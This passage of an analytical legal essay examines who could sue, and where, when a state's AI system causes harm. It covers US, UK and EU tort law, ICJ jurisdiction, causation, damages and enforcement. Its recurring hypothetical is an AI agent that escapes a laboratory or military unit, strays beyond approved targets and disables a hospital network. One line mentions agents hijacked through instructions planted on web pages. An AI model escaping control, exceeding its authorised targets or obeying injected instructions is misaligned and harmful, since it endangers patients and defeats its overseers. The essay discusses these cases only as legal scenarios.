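Suppose a federal laboratory is testing the agent when it escapes and shuts down the Ohio hospital. The hospital will lose if it argues that the laboratory should never have built the agent or should have spent more on containing it, because those are policy choices. It might win if a technician forgot to switch a firewall back on. It also has a real chance if the laboratory's binding rules required a containment check and the staff skipped it, as in *Berkovitz*. If the rules were only guidance, the government would say that staff were free to depart from them. An agency that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to avoid writing firm safety rules.

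A claim based on **failure to regulate** is the weakest. If a private company's system did the damage, the hospital would face the same obstacle as someone suing a foreign host state, because whether to license or inspect a developer is a policy choice. The White House accord on AI does not help, since it does not require officials to take any specific step. The hospital would have a stronger claim if Congress required an agency to see test results before approving a model and the agency approved one without them.

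In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. If a US tax office's chatbot gave a taxpayer the wrong deadline and she lost a refund, she would probably get nothing, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that this exclusion covers careless statements as well as lies. A patient at a federal veterans' hospital who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice might have a better chance, by accusing the staff of malpractice for letting it answer unsupervised. Courts regularly hear malpractice claims against federal hospitals, but the government would still argue that introducing the chatbot was a policy choice and therefore exempt.

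### The British and European rules

The UK's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for the wrongs of its servants and agents much as a private employer would be. It has no list of exceptions like the American one, so the widow could at least argue in a British court that the tax office owed her a duty of care when it gave advice. British judges instead limit claims by holding that a public body seldom has a duty to protect people from harm by someone else, which would defeat most claims over a failure to regulate. The 1947 Act originally barred claims by service members, but Parliament suspended that bar in 1987. A British soldier injured in training by a faulty AI system could therefore sue, though combat claims still face a judge-made immunity.

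An EU member state must compensate people it harms by breaking EU law. The EU's Court of Justice established this in *Francovich* (1991), after Italy failed to carry out a directive protecting the workers of insolvent companies. The claimant must show that the broken rule was meant to give rights to individuals, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in a claim about poor supervision. In *Peter Paul* (2004), people who had lost deposits in a German bank blamed the regulator, and the Court held that the EU's banking directives gave them no right to compensation for defective supervision. Someone injured by an AI system that a national authority should have taken off the market would have to explain why the EU's AI Act is different. The Act lets people complain to the authorities, which helps a little, but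 it is not clear that this gives them a right to competent supervision.

### When the supplier shares the protection

Since the Act excludes contractors, a victim can sue the company that supplied the system. The company may answer that it only followed the government's instructions. This defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed in training. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward.

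The Supreme Court reasoned that the government could not be sued over its choice of design, and that letting people sue the manufacturer instead would interfere with that choice. The manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers it knew about. The defence does not normally cover standard products or features that the government never specified. In the Court's example, the maker of an air-conditioning unit ordered by cooling capacity alone can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

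In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court stopped lower courts from stretching this defence. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at a US base in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its rules required. Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor, but the lower courts dismissed his claim because it arose in a war zone. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, holding that *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the government directed the specific conduct that the claimant complains about.

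Most AI suppliers would therefore struggle to use the defence. A chatbot that an agency buys off the shelf is a standard product. Even a contract for a custom model usually describes what the system should achieve, not every behaviour it learns in training, just as a contract for an air conditioner might specify only its cooling capacity. A supplier would have its strongest case if the military asked for a particular change, such as removing the step in which a human confirms a target. If the supplier warned of the danger and then made exactly that change, *Boyle* would probably protect it. Some courts limit the defence to military equipment.

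The same distinction matters to the companies that the US government now hires to disrupt foreign criminals' computers. Under *Yearsley* (1940), a contractor is not liable for carrying out work that the government validly authorised. A company that attacked an approved server could use that defence against an American who owned the server. *Hencely* suggests that the company could not use it if its AI agent went beyond the approved targets and entered the Ohio hospital's network.

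The three dissenting judges warned that such lawsuits would expose military decisions to juries and sensitive documents to lawyers. Contractors are also likely to pass on the cost, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that they were poised to reconsider their pricing. Congress could widen the protection by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) cites as a precedent the law protecting contractors who took part in nuclear weapons tests. That law turned claims against them into claims against the government, which the exception for policy choices could then defeat.

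### Texas City

On the morning of 16 April 1947, a fire on the cargo ship *Grandcamp* set off about 2,300 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the harbour of Texas City, Texas. A second ship, the *High Flyer*, exploded about 15 hours later. The blasts killed 568 people and injured 3,500, according to the ABA Journal's *April 16, 1947*.

The fertiliser belonged to a US government programme to grow food in countries under military occupation after the war. Federal officials had set the specifications and controlled production. Dock workers later testified that the bags had arrived too hot to handle, as HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025) recounts.

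About 8,500 people sued under the new Act. The Fifth Circuit counted roughly 1,510 claims for deaths, 988 for injuries and 5,987 for property (*In Re Texas City Disaster Litigation*, 1952). The courts chose one test case, brought by the family of Henry Dalehite, a ship's captain who had died. The trial judge found the government negligent in adopting the programme at all, in how it had the fertiliser made, packed, labelled and shipped, and in failing to warn people who handled it. The family won $75,000, but the appeals court reversed the judgment.

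The government won *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) in the Supreme Court by four votes to three. The majority held that the negligent decisions, including those on the temperature of the bags and the wording of the labels, were all part of a plan that senior officials had made, and so were discretionary. It also refused to hold the government liable just because the activity was extra-hazardous. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that the old rule had merely changed to "The King can do only little wrongs". *Gaubert* later dropped the idea that an official's rank decides whether a decision is discretionary, but a challenge to the safety standards of a national programme would still face the discretionary function exception.

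The victims turned to Congress, which passed a relief act in 1955. By 1957 the government had made about 1,400 awards totaling nearly $17 million, an average of around $12,000. The plaintiffs had sued for $200 million, which was surely inflated, but the Dalehite family's award at trial had been six times the average payment.

### Nuclear testing

The United States carried out nearly 200 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1945 and 1962, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. Fallout from many of the tests in Nevada drifted over towns in Utah and Arizona, whose residents became known as downwinders. Nobody can count the deaths exactly because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other. US health agencies estimated in the early 2000s that fallout from all countries' tests would eventually cause roughly 11,000 extra cancer deaths among Americans.

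Nearly 1,200 people sued in *Allen v. United States*. In 1984, a federal judge in Utah ruled for the claimants in ten of 24 test cases, finding that officials had been negligent in monitoring the fallout and warning people about it. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 1987. It held that how to monitor and whom to warn were policy choices, though it did not dispute that the officials had been careless. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

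In 1990, 28 years after the last atmospheric test, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which included an apology. Downwinders with certain cancers could receive $50,000, and people who had taken part in the tests could receive up to $75,000. Claimants had to show they had been in a listed place at the right time and had a listed disease, but Silversmith, a journalist at the *Arizona Mirror*, notes that they did not have to prove that radiation had caused it. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026) shows 27,310 awards to downwinders under the old rules, worth about $1.37 billion, and 5,310 refusals.

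Congress let the programme lapse in June 2024, and for a year nobody could file a claim. In July 2025 Congress revived it, raised the standard payment to $100,000 and extended eligibility to people in more places and to residents of certain areas near radioactive waste from the wartime bomb project. The new deadline for claims is 31 December 2027, according to a health centre's guide, *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. By 26 February 2026 the government had approved 1,946 claims under the new law, worth $136.9 million, and about 12,000 were pending.

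In 2025 the larger payment of $100,000 bought less than the original $50,000 had in 1990, because US consumer prices were nearly two and a half times as high. The programme's boundaries also excluded people downwind of the first nuclear explosion, which took place in New Mexico in July 1945, until 2025. In 2026 members of the House of Representatives from both parties proposed adding more communities, raising the maximum payment and extending the programme by 15 years, according to the Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

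### Asking the legislature to pay

The legislature would probably compensate victims of a government AI disaster in a similar way, years later and at a rate it chooses. In some ways a statutory scheme would suit them better than a lawsuit. Congress did not make downwinders prove negligence or causation, and patients harmed by an AI system might find causation just as hard to prove, for instance if many of them would have fallen ill anyway. But a legislature does not have to create a scheme, and it can let one expire.

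A lawsuit that is likely to fail may still be worth bringing. In both disasters a trial judge examined the evidence and found the government negligent. Higher courts overturned the awards, but the victims could still take those findings to Congress. Foreign victims have much less to gain from suing. The exclusion of harm abroad would probably end their case before any judge looked at the evidence, and they cannot vote for the legislature that would have to pay them.

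## Bringing a claim before an international court

Only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice. The hospital that lost its network to a foreign military's AI agent cannot file there, so it has to persuade its own government to take up the claim. When a government does so, lawyers call it espousal, or diplomatic protection.

### Why the claim belongs to the government

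Once a government espouses a claim, the claim is legally its own. The Court's predecessor said in *Mavrommatis* (1924) that a state which takes up a national's case is asserting its own right to have its nationals treated as international law requires. The government can therefore refuse to act, accept a low settlement, or drop the case in return for a trade concession, and the hospital may have no legal way to stop it. It is also unclear whether the government must hand over any compensation it wins. In its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, the International Law Commission only recommended that it do so.

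A government can normally bring a claim only on behalf of its own nationals, and a company usually has the nationality of the country where it is registered. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. A hospital company registered in Luxembourg would normally need Luxembourg to bring its claim, wherever its patients live.

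The victim must also have tried the courts of the state it accuses, which for the hospital could mean years of litigation abroad. Under the 2006 articles, this requirement does not apply if those courts offer no reasonable prospect of redress, or if the victim had no relevant connection with that state when the injury happened. The hospital never had dealings with the foreign military, so it should be exempt, but a clinic that had bought a chatbot from a foreign health ministry might not be. The requirement also does not apply if the government is the victim, for instance because it owns the hospital.

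Guinea's claim on behalf of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo shows how slow espousal can be. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled Diallo, a Guinean businessman. Guinea filed the case in 1998 and eventually asked for about $11.6 million. In 2012 the Court awarded $95,000, which it said was meant to repair Diallo's injury.

### Which AI powers have consented

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the defendant state has consented. A state may consent to a single case even after another state has filed it, as France did twice in the 2000s when the Republic of the Congo and Djibouti complained about French criminal proceedings. A state accused of releasing a destructive AI agent is unlikely to do the same, so the claimant needs consent the state has already given in a treaty or a general declaration.

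A state that makes a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice can sue any other state that has made one. In return, it undertakes to appear if one of them sues it (International Court of Justice, *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory*, 2022). Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction, although no state has to accept it. In July 2024, the United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed 74 states that had made such a declaration.

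The United States and China, which have the most powerful AI systems, are not among them. The table summarises the main AI powers' positions, based on the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*.

| State | Accepts general jurisdiction? | Exclusions that could affect an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China, Russia, France, Israel, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | No | – |
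| United Kingdom | Yes | Claims by present or former Commonwealth members; claims without six months' notice |
| Canada | Yes | Claims by Commonwealth members; claims without six months' notice |
| Germany | Yes | Deployment of armed forces abroad; military use of German territory |
| India | Yes | Claims by present or former Commonwealth members; armed conflict, national security and defence |
| Japan | Yes | None specific to military or cyber activity |
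| Australia | Yes | None specific to military or cyber activity |

If the hospital is in Manchester and the agent was American or Chinese, the UK has no declaration from the other state to rely on. Australia has the same problem with the United States over the Medicare portal. If the hospital is in Melbourne and the agent was British, both states have made declarations, but the UK's excludes disputes with Commonwealth members such as Australia.

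Germany's declaration excludes disputes over military deployments abroad and over the use of German territory for military purposes. A cyber unit that releases an agent from a barracks near Bonn has arguably not deployed abroad, but it has arguably used German territory for military purposes. Because declarations work reciprocally, a defendant can also rely on the claimant's exclusions. If Germany sued Japan over a Japanese military agent, Japan could try to invoke Germany's exclusions.

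States can also withdraw their acceptance. France did so in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States followed in October 1985 because of Nicaragua's case over the contras. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects ‘Compulsory’ World Court Jurisdiction* (1985), the United States said it would still go to the Court if the parties specifically agreed or a treaty required it. A withdrawal does not end a case already before the Court, so a claimant has a reason to file quickly. The British and Canadian notice periods prevent a quick filing, and either government could use the six months to add an exclusion that takes effect immediately.

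A claim can also fail because of a state that is not a party to the case. In *East Timor* (1995), the Court declined to decide Portugal's claim against Australia because it would first have had to rule on whether Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction, had acted lawfully. The same problem would arise if a US military AI agent caused damage and the claimant sued Germany for knowingly lending it servers.

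The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without any state's consent, as it did on climate change. An opinion might establish that states must control AI developers, but it would not award anyone damages.

### Consent through a treaty: flight MH17

Many treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to an international body, and a state accepts that clause when it joins. Bosnia could sue Serbia over Srebrenica because both were parties to the Genocide Convention, which has such a clause. But the judges can then decide only whether the defendant broke that treaty.

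On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Russia has never accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but it is a party to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under Article 84, a state can bring a dispute about the treaty to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the losing side can appeal to the Court. According to Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, no other existing treaty allows appeals of this kind to the Court.

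The Netherlands and Australia filed their claim in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 a large majority of the ICAO Council found Russia responsible for the downing. According to ICAO, the case centered on Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council issued its formal decision on 30 June. Foysal describes it as the Council's first decision on the merits of any dispute. The Council ruled even though Russia did not take part in the final phase.

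The same clause would cover an AI-controlled air defence battery that mistook an airliner for a bomber. It would not help the hospital, and it would probably not cover an agent that disabled an airport's control tower, because that is hard to describe as using a weapon against an aircraft in flight.

The ruling has not produced any money so far. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reported that the two claimants had asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparation, with fixed timelines. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, it argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict. It also disputes attribution and the standard of proof. Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026, almost twelve years after the crash, and by then nobody had put a figure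 on what it might owe.

TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* reports a complaint by Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. Her description of the Council is fair, whatever the merits of Russia's case. The appeal partly addresses her complaint, because Foysal expects the Court to re-examine both the facts and the law.

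### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The natural place for a similar clause would be a binding treaty on AI, and one such treaty already exists. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature, including by countries outside Europe (Council of Europe, 2024).

Under Article 14, each party must make accessible and effective remedies available to people whose human rights have been violated through the use of AI systems. They should be able to get enough information to contest a decision and to complain to a competent authority. But each party provides these remedies within its own legal system, and only as far as its other international obligations already require them. A patient might rely on Article 14 against her own government, but the article gives that government no claim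 against the state whose agent shut down the hospital.

The convention also leaves out most of what the hospital would complain about. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. For private companies not working for a public authority, each party can either apply the convention's principles or take other measures. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine prefers other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the convention's coverage of public and private users to its origins in the Council of Europe.

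If two parties disagree about the convention, Article 29 directs them to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. It does not refer them to a court, and no article requires one state to compensate another.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count toward those three. China, India and Russia have not signed.

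### Proving that the breach caused the loss

A claimant that finds a court with jurisdiction still has to connect its loss to the state's wrongful act. The International Court of Justice awards compensation only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the two. In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, but the Court applied this test and awarded Bosnia no compensation for that breach, because nobody had shown that the massacre would not have happened if Serbia had fulfilled its duty.

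A claimant suing a host state over an AI company's accident would have to show that an inspection or a licence condition would have prevented the escape.

The Court was more generous to claimants in its 2022 judgment on reparations in *Congo v. Uganda*. Uganda had occupied Ituri, a district in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the judges required Uganda to prove that particular injuries there did not result from its failures as an occupier. A claimant could argue that a government has at least as much control over companies in its own territory as Uganda had over Ituri. But the judges tied their reasoning to occupation, and most courts would probably be reluctant to extend it.

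**Evidence about the agent.** The hospital should start with its own server logs and copies of its disks made before anyone rebuilt the network. These could show that an intruder, not a faulty update, caused the outage. Traces in the code or the sequence of commands might point to a particular AI model. To link the attack to the cyber unit, the hospital's government would need records that connect a session with the model to an account, and the account to the unit.

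If the unit ran its own copy of the model, the military holds those records. The Court can ask a state for documents and take note of a refusal, but it cannot search a ministry. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the judges did not insist on the full text.

Experts could also run the same model in a replica of the hospital's network. An AI model may act differently each time, so repeated tests would produce a rate. If the agent broke into the patient records in 30 runs out of 100, that would be good evidence that its owners should have expected something similar, but much weaker evidence that this agent caused this outage.

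Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, explains that lawyers test causation in two steps. They first ask whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and then whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. He thinks a state that releases an AI cyber tool without adequate testing should answer for the tool's predictable behaviour, including its spread. His example is the Stuxnet malware, which was reportedly designed for specific industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. No international court has yet applied this reasoning to AI.

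The defendant state will probably blame somebody else for the damage. The company that built the model may have trained it badly, the hospital may have left an old server unpatched, or a criminal may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions on a web page it read. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the International Court of Justice said that a state does not escape reparation merely because its conduct was one of several causes. Depending on the circumstances, the judges may order one wrongdoer to pay for everything or divide the loss among the wrongdoers.

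In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania had to compensate the United Kingdom in full, £843,947, even though nobody proved that it had laid the mines. A case involving a hijacked AI agent is harder. Marques argues that known techniques, such as corrupting a model's training data, are foreseeable and so do not break the chain of causation, though a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might. This distinction is sensible, but the techniques change quickly, so lawyers would have to argue about what the military could have known on the day it released the agent.

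### How the Court fixes the sum

The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 over an invasion, and won in 2005. The two governments could not agree on compensation, so the case returned to the Court. The Congo claimed more than $11 billion. In 2022 the Court awarded $325 million, about 3% of the claim.

Much of the difference came from evidence. The Congo attributed 180,000 civilian deaths to Uganda, but the Court thought the evidence pointed to between 10,000 and 15,000. Because it had few records of individual victims, the Court awarded an overall sum for each type of damage, based on the range the evidence allowed and on what seemed equitable. It awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for looted natural resources. The $225 million also covered injuries, rape, the recruitment of child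 soldiers and mass displacement. Even if all of it had been for deaths, it would have come to between $15,000 and $22,500 per death.

The judges rejected outright a claim of about $5.7 billion for damage to the Congolese economy, because the Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain link between that damage and Uganda's conduct. A government whose payment network froze for a week would probably have the same difficulty winning compensation for lost economic growth.

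In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2018), the Court awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time. Nicaragua had dug channels through a small Costa Rican wetland and felled nearly 300 trees. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million and received $378,890.59, including $120,000 for damage to the wetland's natural goods and services. The Court valued that loss as a whole and said that imperfect evidence about the extent of damage does not always rule out compensation.

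The Court was stricter about expenses. It refused Costa Rica's claim for the salaries of officials who dealt with the incursion, because Costa Rica would have had to pay them anyway. A state can recover salaries only if they are temporary and extraordinary. After a cyberattack, it could recover the cost of outside engineers but not the salaries of the health ministry's regular IT staff.

Suppose the hospital's government claims $40 million: $3 million for new computers, $2 million for outside engineers, $5 million for patients who died or suffered during the outage, and $30 million for lost output in the region. The government can easily prove the first two sums with invoices. The judges could estimate the third if doctors can show which patients a working network would have helped. The claim for lost output would probably fail, so the most the government could realistically expect is $10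 million, and the losing state might not pay it.

### Claims that no state has brought

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. Governments banned some foods and compensated their own farmers. In the UK, restrictions on sheep from the worst-affected hills lasted until 2012. Sweden and the UK kept open the possibility of claiming against the Soviet Union, but no state did so.

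No state sued the Soviet Union over the Chernobyl disaster, and there were good legal reasons for this. The Soviet Union had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice or joined either of the nuclear liability treaties of the time, which put liability on the plant's operator. Claimants would have had to rely on the general duty to prevent cross-border harm, and it was unclear what this duty required of a state with nuclear reactors. European governments had also set very different limits for radioactivity in food, so the Soviet Union could have argued that some of the losses came from governments overreacting.

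Sweden, the UK, France and West Germany also had a self-interested reason not to bring a claim against the Soviet Union. They all had nuclear reactors, and any rule they established would have applied to them after their next accident. Within five months of the accident at Chernobyl, states had negotiated two conventions, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance, but neither required anyone to pay for the damage from Chernobyl.

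No state has sued China in an international court over the origins of Covid-19. The clearest duty is in the International Health Regulations, which require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But disputes under the regulations go to arbitration only if both sides accept it. Some lawyers suggested using the WHO's constitution, which has a clause referring disputes to the International Court of Justice. A state suing on that basis would have had to show that late reporting broke the constitution itself, which contains much less about outbreaks.

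Causation would have been even harder to prove. In June 2025 a scientific group convened by the WHO could not determine how the virus first infected people, partly because China had not shared the data the group requested. Even if a claimant proved that China had delayed its warning, the judges would have had to decide how many deaths in Milan or New York an earlier warning would have prevented, given how the governments there acted once they knew.

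Governments also had reason to fear China's response. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic, and the following month China imposed duties of more than 80% on Australian barley. China said the duties were a response to unfairly cheap imports, but many Australians saw them as punishment. The next pandemic could also begin in any country, so a government that brought a claim could later face one itself.

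All of these reasons apply to AI. Several countries that have accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, such as the UK, Germany and Japan, have AI companies or would like more of them, and a ruling that a host state must pay for an escaped AI agent would apply to them too. Small states without an AI industry have less to fear from such a rule, but they may depend on the defendant for the AI systems they use.

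The Netherlands and Australia were in a better position over MH17. They had little reason to worry about a rule against shooting down airliners, and they did not need to create one because states had adopted Article 3 bis in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

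## Collecting from a state that has lost

When a company ignores a court's order to pay, court officers can sell its vans and empty its bank account, but they can rarely do the same to a foreign state. A separate rule, immunity from execution, protects state property from seizure even when the state had no immunity from being sued. Suppose the hospital is in Manchester and wins £10 million from the foreign military in an English court, and the foreign government doesn't reply. The hospital then has to find property of that government that a judge will let it take.

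### Which property a court can seize

The International Court of Justice dealt with seizure separately in its 2012 judgment between Germany and Italy. German troops had massacred more than 200 villagers at Distomo, in Greece, in 1944. Relatives won a judgment in Greece, took it to Italy, and registered a legal charge over Villa Vigoni, a German cultural centre near Lake Como. The Court held the charge unlawful because Germany used the villa for a non-commercial government purpose and had never agreed to its seizure.

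American law draws a similar line. Stewart (2018), in *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act*, a guide for federal judges, explains that the exceptions allowing seizure are narrower than those allowing a lawsuit, so a judge may have the power to decide a case but not to enforce the decision. The state must be using the property for a commercial activity in the United States, and the property must usually be connected to the claim. Someone who wins a contract case, for example, can seize property the state used in the same business.

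This is a serious problem for anyone injured by an AI system. If the state has not waived its immunity, the FSIA's matching provision on seizure lets someone with a judgment for an injury collect only from the state's liability insurance, and governments seldom insure their armed forces. Congress added no provision on seizure when it passed JASTA, the 2016 terrorism law, so the families suing Saudi Arabia could win and face the same obstacle.

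The Manchester hospital would be better off. Under the UK's State Immunity Act, a claimant can seize any property that the state uses, or intends to use, for commercial purposes, even if it is unrelated to the claim. But if the state's ambassador certifies that property is not for commercial use, the claimant has to prove that it is.

Some property is almost always safe:

- **Embassies.** Treaties protect embassy buildings, and courts extend the protection to the bank accounts that pay for running them. An embassy could hardly operate if any creditor could freeze its payroll.
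- **Military goods.** In October 2012 a court in Ghana detained the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, for an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered its release that December. Computers that a foreign cyber unit keeps in the United States would probably have the same protection.
- **Central bank reserves.** Governments use reserves to pay for imports and support their currencies. Countries with large financial centres also want foreign governments to keep their money there. In 2011 an American appeals court refused to let bondholders take Argentine central bank money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and held that it did not matter whether the bank was independent of its government.

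Courts normally treat state-owned companies as separate from the state. Stewart describes how relatives with a judgment against Cuba tried to collect money that American firms owed to a Cuban telephone company. An appeals court stopped them, although companies controlled by the Cuban government held most of the telephone company's shares. If a government's AI laboratory sold subscriptions in the United States, the laboratory's bank account there would likewise be safe from a judgment against the government. It would be much less safe from a judgment against the laboratory itself, because a claimant can often seize the assets of a state company that does business in the United States, including assets unconnected with the claim.

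A valid judgment against a state can be hard to collect. The families of Orlando Letelier and his colleague Ronni Moffitt, who were killed by a car bomb in Washington in 1976, won an award against Chile in 1980. They tried to collect it from Chile's national airline, which they said had helped to carry the explosives, but an appeals court refused to allow this in 1984. Chile paid about $2.6 million in 1992 without accepting legal liability, after its dictatorship had ended and an international commission had fixed the sum.

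### What losing states have paid

Governments do sometimes pay. The table compares five claims, two of which cover many separate cases.

| Dispute | Claimed | Awarded or agreed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States | At least $370 million, later about $17 billion | No sum fixed before Nicaragua withdrew in 1991 | Nothing |
| Iran v. United States, over Iran Air flight 655 | Left to the Court | $61.8 million for the families, in a 1996 settlement | $61.8 million |
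| Congo v. Uganda | More than $11 billion | $325 million | $260 million by June 2026 |
| American court judgments against Iran | No single total | More than $56 billion by 2016, on Iran's count | Nothing voluntarily; about $1.75 billion seized in one case |
| Claims against Iraq over Kuwait | $352 billion | $52.4 billion | $52.4 billion |

**Nicaragua.** The United States took no further part after 1985 in Nicaragua's case over US support for the contras, and it rejected the 1986 judgment. The UN Charter lets the winner of a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua did so. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance, although the Charter requires states to abstain from some votes on their own disputes. A new Nicaraguan government, which needed American aid, took office in 1990 and dropped the case in 1991.

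**Iran Air 655.** On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that data from the ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Iran sued in 1989, and the two governments settled before the court decided whether it had jurisdiction. The families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States didn't accept legal liability.

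Uganda called the judgment "unfair and wrong" (TRT World, *Uganda calls ICJ ruling awarding DR Congo reparations 'unfair and wrong'*), but it paid. The order let it pay in five annual instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026. Uganda also had reason to stay on good terms with Congo, as its army had been fighting rebels on Congolese soil, with Congo's consent, since late 2021.

Little of the money has reached the victims. KT Press' *Congo's $260 Million Uganda Reparations Vanish Into Corruption* (2026) reports that Congo's special fund for victims has distributed only tens of millions of dollars. KT Press is a Rwandan outlet, and Rwanda is hostile to Congo's government, but Congolese judges have since found serious wrongdoing at the fund. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they sentenced a former justice minister, Constant Mutamba, to ten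 years of forced labour for diverting more than $20 million. His lawyers say the money is still in the bank and call the case a political plot. allAfrica also reports that the justice ministry launched a first phase of collective reparations, worth $120 million, the same month. A hospital could face a similar wait after its government wins compensation for it.

Most judgments against Iran are default judgments under the terrorism exception, and many include large punitive damages. Claimants collected about $1.75 billion from one set of bonds belonging to Iran's central bank, but only because Congress passed a law in 2012 that identified the case by its docket number. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2016. Iran then sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The court held in 2023 that it had no jurisdiction over the claims about the central bank, but that the United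 States owed compensation for its treatment of Iranian companies.

### How the Security Council made Iraq pay

Iraq paid far more than any other state in the table. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out early in 1991. That April the Security Council affirmed in a resolution that Iraq was liable under international law for any direct loss or damage resulting from the invasion. Iraq accepted the terms because it had lost the war and was under sanctions that stopped it from selling oil.

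The Council then set up the United Nations Compensation Commission in Geneva to examine claims. The Commission was not a court, and Iraq had only a limited right to comment. Claimants had to prove their losses but not that Iraq had broken the law, which the Council had already settled. The Commission dealt with individuals first, and many people who had fled received fixed sums of a few thousand dollars on simple proof that they had left. Similar fixed payments would suit an AI accident that did small amounts of harm to thousands of people.

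The money came from a levy on Iraq's oil exports, paid into a UN fund. The Council first set a ceiling of 30%. The levy was 5% in 2013 and 3% by the final payment, according to TRT World. Significant payments began only after Iraq agreed to sell oil under UN supervision in 1996, and they stopped for more than three years from 2014 while Iraq was fighting Islamic State. In its final report, the United Nations Compensation Commission (2022) counted almost 2.7 million claims and recorded the last payment, of $629,324,488, on 13 January 2022. Iraq was still paying almost two decades after the fall of Saddam Hussein, who had ordered the invasion.

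The Council could not have done this to one of its permanent members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a binding resolution, and the two leading AI powers are among them. A permanent member could also use its veto to protect an ally, so the method might fail against a smaller AI power as well. Even without a veto, a levy on AI would be harder to collect than one on oil. Oil leaves a country through a few pipelines and terminals, whereas private companies sell AI services through data centres in many countries.

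### Countermeasures

A state that cannot get the Council to act may put pressure on the wrongdoer itself. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state may take countermeasures, suspending one of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer ends the breach and makes reparation. In the 1970s, France prevented an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by ordering a stop to some Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators held in 1978 that the American order was not clearly out of proportion.

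If a foreign military's agent shut down its hospitals, a government might suspend a treaty that lets the other state's airlines land. The Articles attach several conditions:

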